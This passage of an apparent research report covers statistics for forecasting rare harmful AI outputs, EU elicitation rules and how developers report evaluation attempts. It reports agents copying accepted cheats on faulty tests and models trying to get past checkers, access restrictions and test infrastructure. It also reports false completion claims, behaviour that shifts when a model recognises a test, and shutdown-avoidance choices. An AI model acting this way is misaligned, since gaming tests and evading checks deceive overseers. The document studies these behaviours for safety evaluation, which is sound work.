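Cheating also spread without any acceptance labels. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

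The evidence that cheating carries over to new tasks is mixed. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all used programming problems with a faulty test. The effect appeared in every other OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models, but not in Claude Opus 5.5. Opus reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

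A similar problem arose among Google DeepMind agents working on mathematics. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where agents looking for useful techniques found fraudulent proofs.

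## Whether behaviour over many samples can be predicted from few

The test by Angell and colleagues used 10,000 answers to each request, and a developer could reasonably object to paying for that many before every release. If 100 answers per request were enough to forecast the result, the test would need about 31,000 answers instead of 3.13 million, and cost would be a weak reason to leave large numbers of attempts out of an evaluation.

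The standard pass@k estimator can't predict behaviour over many samples from only a few, because it needs at least k attempts at each problem. To predict results for a larger k, testers have to assume something about the attempts they haven't made.

### Why the average rate is not enough

An average rate is enough to predict the number of harmful answers, and Broadwater uses it that way, but it does not show how many different requests would eventually get one if people kept asking. That depends on how the rates vary between requests. In all three columns below, the average rate is 1%:

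| Answers per request | Every request at 1% | Rates spread smoothly | A tenth at 10%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 10% |
| 1,000 | above 99.9% | 78% | 10% |

Knowing the any-of-100 rate as well still leaves a wide range of possible any-of-1,000 rates. Suppose 11% of requests get a harmful answer within 100 attempts. The share within 1,000 attempts would still be 11% if the other 89% never got one, and 69% if every request had the same chance of a harmful answer on each attempt. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that the share can't fall outside these limits.

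Estimating each request's rate separately and putting it into the formula for repeated attempts can miss requests that rarely produce harmful answers. A request with a true rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no harmful answer in 100 attempts. The tester would then estimate its rate as zero and predict that it will never produce one, although it has a 99% chance of doing so within 1,000 attempts. The method therefore can never predict a higher share of requests producing harmful answers than the tester has already seen.

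### Fitting a distribution of rates

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating the whole spread of rates. Its method, SABER, assumes that the rates follow a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The average rate is a / (a + b). If a is below 1 and b is large, most requests have very low rates and a few have much higher ones. The "spread smoothly" column above uses a = 0.5 and b = 49.5.

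Averaging (1 − p)^N, the chance of no harmful answer in N attempts, over the Beta distribution gives

**any-of-N harm rate = 1 − B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)**

where B is the beta function, which standard statistical software can calculate. The fraction is also a product of N simpler terms:

**b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + N − 1)/(a + b + N − 1)**

Each term is the chance that the next attempt is harmless if all the earlier ones were. With a = 0.5 and b = 49.5, the chance of a harmful answer is 1% on the first attempt, 0.33% after 100 harmless answers and 0.05% after 1,000. The chance falls because a request that has produced 1,000 harmless answers is probably one with a very low rate of harmful answers, not because the model has changed.

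After a large number of attempts N, the share of requests without a harmful answer is roughly proportional to N^(−a), a power law. With a = 0.5, ten times as many attempts cut this share by a factor of about three, from 22% after 1,000 attempts to 7% after 10,000. For any single request, the chance of no harmful answer falls exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the average's slower decline to the many problems with success rates close to zero. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the decline is not a clean power law and that the exponent changes as the number of attempts grows.

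SABER fits the distribution by finding the values of a and b that make the observed counts most likely. If 100 attempts produce no harmful answers, it therefore treats that result as evidence of a low rate, not as proof that the rate is zero.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests to GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, using attempts designed to get around the models' refusals. They collected 10,000 attempts per request and used 100 of them to predict how often at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. Across 12 combinations of model, judge and type of attempt, SABER's average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 when they estimated each request's rate separately.

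For one combination with Llama, the fitted values were a = 0.54 and b = 16.16, so the average rate was 3.2%. The formula gives an any-of-N rate of 66% for 100 attempts and 89% for 1,000. The measured rate for 1,000 attempts was 88%, while the separate estimates predicted 65%.

SABER can also estimate how many attempts it would take to get a harmful answer to 95% of requests. In three cases, using 200 attempts per request, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. A developer could use this estimate to decide how many repeated requests to allow before blocking an account.

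These are good results for a tenfold extrapolation, though SABER's estimates were too low more often than too high, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. It was also fairly easy to get harmful answers to the requests. Even in the most resistant combination, 72% of them produced at least one harmful answer within 1,000 attempts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a model that complies once in a million attempts.

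### Spending more attempts on the hard cases

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, use the same Beta model to forecast both capability and harmful compliance. They criticise the common practice of fitting a straight line to pass@k estimates on logarithmic axes and extending it. The estimates all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The extended line can also predict a success rate above 100%.

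They also change how testers distribute the attempts. A model that solves one problem 25% of the time and another 75% of the time will almost certainly solve both within 1,000 attempts, so measuring the difference between them wastes attempts. Their method always picks the problem with the fewest successes so far and breaks ties by picking the one with the fewest attempts.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 95 problems on any attempt, and hardly ever solves another five. If a tester divides 1,000 attempts equally, each problem gets ten. Under the rule of Kazdan and colleagues, the 95 easier problems need about 3.3 attempts each for a first success, or 317 in total, which leaves about 137 attempts for each of the five hard problems. The rule helps little if most problems are hard, as they would be in a test of a model that nearly always refuses.

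Kazdan and colleagues predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 from an average of between one and 100 attempts per problem, then checked their forecasts against 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. The tasks were programming, mathematics and harmful requests. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of the other methods across the models and datasets, and for some models the mean squared error was less than a tenth as large. They caution that frontier developers may need to extrapolate several orders of magnitude further than the study did.

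### From a small test set to a whole deployment

The methods above predict what happens when people repeat the same requests. A popular product also receives a huge number of different requests, and the riskiest may be much riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues try to forecast how risky it will be.

They begin with each request's elicitation probability, which is the probability that one answer to it shows the behaviour (the same as its per-sample rate). This gives useful information even if every sampled answer is harmless, because a request with a rate of one in 1,000 is closer to causing trouble than one with a rate of one in a billion. They convert each probability p into a score:

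**score = −log(−log p)**

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods, suggests a pattern for the highest scores. If S is the share of requests that score above a high threshold, log S should often fall roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

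Suppose the line gives a rate of 0.01% for the riskiest request in 100 and 0.1% for the riskiest in 1,000. −log p then falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Because the line is straight, −log p falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The forecast is therefore 0.56% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and about 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues made such forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information, predicting the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, as were 86% of those that went from 900 requests to 90,000.

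A tenfold error matters a lot if the true rate is 5%, but very little if it is one in a trillion. Many of the rates in this experiment were tiny because they were probabilities of producing one exact sentence. Jones and colleagues could calculate these from the model's token probabilities without sampling any answers, but this method misses harmful answers that are worded differently.

They therefore ran a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each request and checking for a telltale keyword. The forecasts of the highest keyword rate were off by 17 percentage points on average, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether that rate would exceed 50%.

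The method also worked for some misbehaviour that no user had asked for. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice under any of the instructions, with an average error of five percentage points. The error rose to 14 points when none of the tested instructions had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it would do as an agent.

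In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the same forecasting method on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic. For each prompt, they measured the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts of the highest probabilities were too low for all 11 models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to predict the results for 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

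Jones and colleagues had found the opposite tendency. Only 34% of their forecasts of the highest rate were too low. Schwarzer and Niekum offer an explanation that fits both results. In their account, random variation in a small test set usually makes the forecast too high, but a rare and unusually risky kind of prompt can make it far too low.

A test set of a million prompts would probably miss a kind of prompt that makes up only one in 100 million. If the ordinary prompts carry no information about the rare kind, a better formula won't help.

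Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In two simple settings, a game about keeping a password secret and a grid with traps, this training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. No one has yet shown that the approach works for the failures that matter most in a commercial model.

### Requests that never get a harmful answer

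Under a Beta distribution, every request gets a harmful answer if someone asks often enough. This is wrong if a filter blocks some requests every time, so Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share of requests whose rate of harmful answers is exactly zero. If that share is 30%, the any-of-N rate levels off at 70%.

It is hard to estimate what share of problems a model can never solve. Kazdan and colleagues give an example in which a model solves half the problems 30% of the time and can never solve the rest. The true pass@k levels off at 50%, but with too few attempts their forecast is too high, because it treats some of the impossible problems as merely hard. Even 10,000 attempts may not be enough to tell the two apart. In the programming data that Singh and Singh analysed, Llama-3-70B never solved 87 of 140 problems. If its success rate on those is zero, 71% of all the problems would remain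 unsolved after 1,000 attempts. If testers use a standard correction that gives each of those problems a tiny positive success rate, the figure is 68%.

Judge errors cause a similar problem. A few false alarms make a request that never produces the behaviour look like one that rarely does, and forecasting over many samples then multiplies the error.

### Different mixtures that look the same

A single Beta distribution can also have the wrong shape. Suppose a tester draws two answers to each request from two models:

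| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rates | Half the requests at zero, half at 20% | Four fifths at 5%, one fifth at 30% |
| Requests with no harmful answer in two | 82% | 82% |
| Requests with one | 16% | 16% |
| Requests with two | 2% | 2% |
| Any-of-100 harm rate | 50% | 99.5% |

Drawing more answers to each request would help the tester tell these models apart, but adding a million more requests of the same kinds would not.

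Singh and Singh prove a general version of this. With n answers per request, the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n can be estimated from the counts. When N is larger than n, the any-of-N rate also depends on higher powers, so different mixtures of rates can produce the same counts but different forecasts. In some exceptional cases, only one mixture is consistent with the counts.

The remaining uncertainty can be large. Singh and Singh calculated that, with 16 attempts per problem in the programming data, pass@1,000 could have been anywhere from 22.5% to 49.7%, even given an unlimited number of similar problems. With 64 attempts per problem, the range shrank to almost nothing around the recorded value of 28.7%.

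This result complicates some advice from Feng and colleagues. They calculate that, for one typical Beta distribution, a tester with 10,000 attempts gets the steadiest estimate of a by making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. This split is efficient if the rates follow a Beta distribution, but ten attempts per request may be too few to reveal that they don't. In their data, the Beta distribution passed a test of fit in 9 of 12 cases.

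In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) combine up to four Beta distributions, using a statistical criterion to choose how many. They tested this on mathematics and science questions, using ten attempts at each to predict the probability that 60 attempts would all succeed. The average error was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for separate estimates. If "success" means a safe answer, the predicted probability is the share of requests that produce no harmful answer in 60 attempts.

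On Tironi and colleagues' largest dataset, with five attempts per question, the criterion always chose a single Beta distribution. A single distribution may have been enough, or five attempts may have been too few to justify a more complicated mixture. For a set of 30 questions with five attempts each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. Tironi and colleagues recommend direct estimates whenever testers have made as many attempts as they want to predict.

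### When attempts or users change

All these models of repeated attempts assume that each attempt at a request has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Kazdan and colleagues exclude cases in which a model reflects on its mistakes or repairs a program after seeing an error message. A person who learns from each refusal how to ask better will do better than the forecast, and someone who loses their account partway through will do worse.

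A forecast also applies only to requests like those in the test. Feng and colleagues warn that *a* and *b* can change if the mix of requests changes. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users adapt to a model or find new uses for it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts.

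Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test requests from past conversations or a small trial release, then updating the forecast as new requests arrive. This should work best for ordinary use that changes slowly. It will work less well for a new product, or for a small group of people who misuse the model and whose requests are too rare to appear in the sample.

### Checking a forecast

Testers can check a forecast directly on a subset of requests. Suppose they draw 100 answers to each of 300 requests and use them to forecast the any-of-1,000 rate. They could then choose 30 of the requests at random and draw another 900 answers to each. This would take 57,000 answers in total, compared with 300,000 if they drew 1,000 for every request. If the true rate were 70%, the estimate from the 30 requests would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the check would expose a bad forecast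 but not a slightly inaccurate one.

Singh and Singh recommend reporting direct measurements separately from forecasts, and including the range of results that the data allow without assuming a particular distribution. A developer that drew 100 answers per request would publish the any-of-100 rate as a measurement and the any-of-1,000 rate as a forecast. An any-of-1,000,000 rate from the same data would depend almost entirely on the assumed distribution.

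## How much elicitation the rules require and what developers report

A developer who publishes an any-of-100 rate chooses the number of answers, the prompts and the standard for harm. In the European Union, regulation also covers some of these choices. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission released in July 2025, is a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause harm on a very large scale. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test such models.

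Companies don't have to sign the Code. They can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, but it gives the Commission's AI Office a detailed list of commitments to check.

### What signatories commit to

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to elicit a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". (Affordances are what a model's set-up lets it do, such as use a tool.) The techniques should reduce the risk that testers underestimate the model because they didn't try hard enough, and the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by doing badly on purpose. The appendix's examples are fine-tuning, better prompts, and adapting test-time compute (the computation used when the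 model runs), rate limits, scaffolds and tools.

Whatever techniques they choose, signatories must at least:

- match the elicitation abilities of the misusers who are relevant to the risk in question
- match the context in which they expect people to use the model, including its scaffold and tools.

The expected context includes any product the company is planning or considering. It also includes products people have built on similar models, if the company knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. So if customers take a majority vote over 20 answers from last year's model, the company may have to test this year's model the same way, even if its own chatbot gives only one answer.

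The Code therefore combines two of the three views in this debate, and signatories have to satisfy both. It does not mention best-of-n sampling by name, but the technique uses test-time compute and usually needs a scaffold. Suppose a company sells a writing assistant that shows the best of eight drafts, and also worries that criminals could use the underlying model for hacking. It would have to test the assistant with eight drafts and the reranker used in the product. It would also have to test the model's hacking ability separately, with as many attempts and as good a verifier as those criminals could manage.

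No rule requires signatories to measure propensity without selection, but they could easily justify doing so. Appendix 3.1 calls for internal validity, which roughly means that a test should measure what testers think it measures. If testers want to measure the model's own tendencies, a rate that also depends on a reranker doesn't meet that standard.

### What testers still have to decide

The Code does not specify a number of attempts, a temperature, a token limit or a type of selector. Signatories can report either an average rate or the share of tasks with at least one success. The elicitation rules also do not cover how often a judge may be wrong.

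It is also unclear what it means to elicit a propensity. Suppose an agent deceives its user in 2% of ordinary jobs and in 30% of jobs where it has learned that another model will replace it. If every ordinary job carries the same 2% risk each time it is run, testers who run each one 100 times will see deception at least once in about 87% of them. A company could present any of these three figures as the result of thorough elicitation.

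On one reading, testers should push the model until it misbehaves. On another, they should create conditions in which it behaves normally, for example by making the test realistic enough that the model is unlikely to hide its usual behavior. The first reading fits better with the general aim of not missing a serious risk, while the second fits better with the duties to match the expected use and to prevent deception during tests. A company could satisfy both by reporting the 2% and 30% figures separately, with the conditions for each.

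The duty to match misusers leaves companies just as much discretion, because they write their own risk scenarios. If a model succeeds at an attack in 0.5% of attempts, an amateur who tries ten times has a 5% chance of at least one success, while a gang that tries 500 times has a 92% chance. A company whose scenario includes only the amateur can follow the rule and still get a reassuring result.

The number of attempts can affect whether outsiders test a model. Signatories normally need independent evaluators, but a model is exempt if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition for this exemption is that the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. Suppose the old and new models both solve 40% of tasks at the first attempt, but within ten attempts the old one solves 50% and the new one 80%. The new model would meet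 this condition if the benchmarks counted only first attempts.

The Code has other conditions that should catch such a case. The company must not know of any difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk, and it must leave a wide safety margin for measurement error. A company that knew about the gap could not honestly claim the exemption, but one that had made only one attempt per task might not know the gap existed.

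### Computing power, time and access

Appendix 3.4 of the Code comes closest to requiring repeated attempts. Signatories must give their evaluation teams enough computing power for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs, parallel execution, and re-runs". They must also provide enough engineers to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. METR asks testers to correct much the same problems, which it calls spurious failures.

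Where appropriate, the teams should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and raw outputs such as logits, the scores used to calculate each token's probability. Importance sampling needs those probabilities, so an outside tester with this access could use it to estimate how often a closed model gives a rare harmful answer without drawing millions of samples.

Teams also need time, and the rules give 20 working days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a shorter schedule. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, which is 15 working days if both dates count. It did not receive the versions that OpenAI intended to launch until 6 November, a week before the final report.

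The 20 days are an example, not a fixed minimum, so this schedule does not show a breach. But with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. (Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.) Testers would have learned little about the second version from repeated sampling on the first, so they need enough time after the last change to run the test again.

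### Enforcement

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models or order a recall were due to start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, writes that models already on the market would have two years to comply, which gives them until August 2027.

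GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out between September and November 2026, so the longer grace period does not cover them. Whether five attempts or 500 count as state-of-the-art elicitation will depend on how the AI Office uses its powers. The Office may learn more than the public, because signatories send it reports that can include commercial secrets.

Lawmakers have used the amount of training computation to decide which models to regulate. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that growing use of inference computation could undermine this kind of regulation. If extra computation at the time of use can replace some of the training, a model below the threshold may do things that once required a model above it.

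Davidson and colleagues estimated that, on one mathematics benchmark, choosing among 100 answers improves scores as much as a 26-fold increase in training computation. At that rate, a model trained with about 4 × 10^23 operations could score like one at the EU threshold. Other tasks may gain far less, and a regulator is unlikely to want to supervise every small model that someone might run 100 times.

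Ord also argued that the consequences depend on how the extra computation is used. If users have to pay for it each time they run a model, stolen weights are less valuable, because the thief also needs a lot of computing power. If developers use it inside the company to train better models, the consequences are harder to predict.

The Code partly addresses the problem. Signatories recognise that risk assessments should consider the computing resources available when people use a model, and they can choose to have an increase in inference compute trigger a new, lighter evaluation. For example, a company could test again before launching a mode that makes ten times as many attempts. But these commitments apply only to models the Act already treats as posing systemic risk, so they don't cover a smaller model that becomes dangerous when given many attempts.

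### What developers reported in 2025

Companies used repeated attempts before the EU asked for state-of-the-art elicitation, but not consistently. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations lacked best-of-n sampling, which it considered a basic technique.

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risks, compared what eight developers had published with the requirements of Appendix 3.2:

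| Developer and model | Attempts and budgets reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Five attempts (pass@5) in long-form virology tests; flexible token limits in hacking tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts (pass@12) at capture-the-flag tasks and simulated networks; several runs in some tests of AI research |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests; 50 retries in "deceptive-alignment" tests; 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours in machine-learning research |
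| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | None mentioned |

Readers cannot tell from the documents of the five companies in the last row whether those companies made more than one attempt per task.

The figures for the other three are hard to compare. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts, 72% in 12 and 99.5% in 50. A reader who saw only the final scores could mistake it for three quite different models.

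Google DeepMind's two kinds of research run are easier to interpret because both take about 32 hours in total, one as 43 runs of 45 minutes and the other as 16 runs of two hours. Testers can therefore see whether the model does better with many short attempts or fewer long ones.

The 50 retries in the deceptive-alignment tests probably measured ability. Google DeepMind argued in its safety case that its model was unable to scheme, and retries are a sensible way to look for an ability that rarely shows. The same test would not show how often Gemini tries to deceive anyone during ordinary work.

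### How OpenAI counts attempts in 2026

OpenAI used several counting methods for GPT-6 Astra's capability tests:

| Test | What OpenAI counts | How it recognises success |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome | Progress pooled over five attempts | A program checks for 16 signs of progress |
| SRE-Bench: working out how a compiled program functions | The first attempt, and the best of four with the total tokens used | The solution must meet six objectives |
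| ExploitGym: turning a known flaw into a working attack | Success rate at different numbers of output tokens, up to a limit | The model obtains hidden text, and a judge model confirms that it used the intended flaw |
| MLE-Bench Revised: machine-learning competitions | Up to three submissions, with the model seeing its score | Comparison with a set of strong solutions |
| Attack on a real browser | One long project with up to 64 subagents | Human experts check the result |

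ExploitBench credits a model for every sign of progress it achieves in any of five attempts, so the model's score can be higher than that of its best attempt. For example, if the first attempt achieves four of the 16 signs, the second achieves three different ones and the other three attempts add nothing, the model gets 7/16, or 44%, although its best attempt alone would score 25%. If any attempt gains full control of the target program, the model gets full marks for that flaw. This scoring makes sense if an attacker could combine partial results from several attempts, but it doesn't show what a typical attempt achieves.

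The security company Irregular, which also tested Astra, reported both how many scenarios a model solved at least once and its average success rate. On a set of ten long hacking scenarios, Astra solved nine at least once and had an average success rate of 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six at least once, with an average of 27%. The number solved at least once is useful for assessing the threat from a patient attacker who can keep trying, while the average shows how reliable an attack would be.

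In the browser test, it is hard to define a single attempt. Astra worked for 29 hours before its first success, against a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Its subagents could explore different ideas in parallel throughout. OpenAI reports this as one project, but a tester who gave a single agent one attempt would be running a different test. For systems like this, the number of agents and the hours or tokens they used are more informative than n.

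Refusals can change a score as much as extra attempts can. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63.33%. OpenAI also calculated an upper bound by counting refusals and incomplete safe answers as correct, which raised the score to 54 questions, or 90%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, on this test if the incomplete answers were treated as refusals. The raw score is below the expert baseline of 80%, and both adjusted scores are above it.

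All of these results are lower bounds, as OpenAI acknowledges, because longer runs, more fine-tuning or a different scaffold might bring out more.

### How companies report misbehaviour

For misbehaviour, OpenAI mostly reports the share of all test runs in which it occurred:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a checker that has denied an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looking for a way past a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
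| Attacking the test's own infrastructure when a hacking task is very hard | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causing an unintended outcome in office work, without a confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The confirmation policy is a set of instructions, which users get by default, about when the agent must ask before acting. The last two rows therefore separate the model's own tendencies from those of a system closer to the product. The policy cut the rate by more than half for Sol but made little difference for Astra.

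None of the figures in this table comes from keeping the best or worst of several runs. OpenAI does count repeated attempts when it tests resistance to deliberate attacks, and a model passes those tests only if it stays safe every time. This division is reasonable, since an attacker will try again but a user who wants honest work will not look for the worst result.

OpenAI warns that many of these rates are weak evidence of how its models behave in ordinary use, because it designed the tests to provoke misbehaviour. In a test of false claims about coding work, it also left out the standard instructions that discourage such claims in its products.

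Anthropic uses a similar approach in its automated audit. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for a particular behaviour or state, and Anthropic reports the share that score 6 or more. The cut-off matters, as a judge's threshold for harm does, because a model with many scores of 5 would look better than one with a few scores of 6.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong author cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more for treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a choice in 43% of the audit's transcripts, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 36%. More samples can't solve this problem. If a model is honest in tests because it recognises them, even 10,000 answers won't show how honest it is when it doesn't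 think it is being tested.

Some of Anthropic's capability tests rely on people to do the elicitation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which experts worked with Mythos 5.2 on biology and chemistry projects for up to 16 hours. Anthropic singled out the highest-rated report but added that none had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The experts chose which of the model's suggestions to pursue, so each report already reflected a good deal of selection before Anthropic singled out the best one.

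Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the next biological threshold, but asked what score would have crossed it. The same question applies to any best-of-n result, because a developer who sets the threshold after seeing the scores can choose one that the best attempt does not reach. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) at least lists the evaluations used to assess each threshold separately from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results were meant to count toward the threshold.

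### AISI's proposals

AISI's proposals would make such results easier to interpret. It wants testers to report a curve of performance against inference budget, document their protocol, compare models at matched budgets, and look for the minimum informative budget, the smallest one that still gives a useful answer.

The following invented results show why one budget is not enough:

| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B |
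|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 20% |
| 10 million | 35% | 40% |
| 50 million | 38% | 60% |

Model A looks more dangerous at 1 million tokens, but model B does at 50 million, where its score is still rising quickly. Ten million tokens would be enough to tell which model will do better with a large budget, but even 50 million would be too few to find the most that B can do. The smallest informative budget therefore depends on what testers want to know, and they can't find it without first trying some larger budgets.

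OpenAI reports its ExploitGym success rate at different numbers of output tokens. Such a curve requires little more testing than a single score, because testers can record when each success occurred during one long run. They need separate runs for each smaller token budget only if the model changes its strategy when it knows its budget.

Models differ in token use and price, which complicates matching their budgets. With four attempts each on SRE-Bench, Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol. A million output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2 cost $40, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that price, $100 would buy 2.5 million output tokens, compared with 50 million from a model priced at $2 per million.

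In a misuse test, it is fairer to compare models at equal spending, because a misuser has a limited budget and can choose the model. Research on how models improve may benefit more from comparing them at equal token counts, because companies can change their prices at any time. A protocol that records attempts, tokens and prices allows both comparisons.

### Two example specifications

The two specifications below are illustrations, not standards that anyone has adopted. All the results used to explain them are invented.

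| | Hacking test | Deception test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could a small criminal group break into a typical company's network? | How often does an office agent falsely report that it has finished a job? |
| Actor or product | A group that can spend $100 on each company and retry without being noticed | An agent that makes four attempts and shows the report its reranker prefers |
| Model | The version with the fewest safeguards | The released version, with its usual instructions |
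| Tasks | 50 simulated networks | 500 office jobs, some of them impossible |
| Attempts (n) | 20 runs per network, to estimate pass@10 | Eight runs per job |
| Selector | A program that checks whether the run obtained a hidden file | None for the model's own rate; the product's reranker for the rate users see |
| Budget per run | 50 million tokens | The product's usual limit |
| Judge check | A person reads successful runs to look for cheating, starting with networks solved only once or twice | People read every report flagged by a judge model, and 300 that it did not flag |
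| Numbers reported | Pass@1 and pass@10, successes on each network, cost per success, and results at 2, 10 and 50 million tokens | The model's own rate, the rate users see, variation between jobs, and signs that the model recognised a test |

If a run in the hacking test costs $10, about what AISI paid on average for runs with this token limit, the criminals can afford ten attempts per company, so the test estimates pass@10. Making 20 runs per network instead of ten gives a steadier estimate. If the model breaks into a network in two runs out of 20, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 76%. The whole test takes 1,000 runs, which would cost about $10,000.

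Which model version to test depends on the group's access. Anthropic sells the same model as Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, and as Mythos 5.2, which approved organisations can use with fewer of those safeguards. Testing Fable with its safeguards on would show what an ordinary customer could get. Testing with the fewest safeguards is more cautious, and covers criminals who steal an approved customer's account or get around the safeguards.

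The test would provide little evidence about a group that spent $10,000 on one company, which would pay for 1,000 attempts. If all 20 test runs on a network fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still about 14%, and 1,000 attempts could produce a success even at a much lower rate. Even 1,000 failed test runs would not rule out a success, because the upper bound would be 0.3%, and at that rate another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer worried about such a group would therefore need a safety margin or evidence about why the runs failed.

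In the deception test, testers can use the same runs to measure both the model and the product. Eight runs on each of 500 jobs produce 4,000 reports. If the judge flags 120 of them and people confirm that 80 are deceptive, the model's own rate is 2%. The testers then split each job's eight reports into two groups of four and let the reranker choose one from each group, which gives 1,000 reports of the kind users would see. If 50 of these are deceptive, the displayed rate is 5%.

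Choosing at random among the four reports would have left the rate at about 2%, and no method of choosing could have raised it above 8%. The reranker in this example favours false reports, perhaps because they sound more successful. Testing the model alone would have missed most of the deception that users see, and a tester who measured only the product might have blamed the model for it.

The judge may also have missed some deceptive reports. If people read 300 unflagged reports and find none, up to about 1% of the remaining unflagged reports could still be deceptive. That would be about 36 more, which would bring the model's own rate close to 3%. Testers would have to read more reports, not run more jobs, to narrow this range.

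The margin of error should reflect the variation between jobs, because eight reports on the same job are not eight independent pieces of evidence about other jobs. Testers should also compare the deception rate in runs where the model seemed to recognise a test with the rate in the other runs. A large gap would suggest that the 2% rate may not hold in real offices, although a small gap would not prove that it does.

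### Cost and comparability

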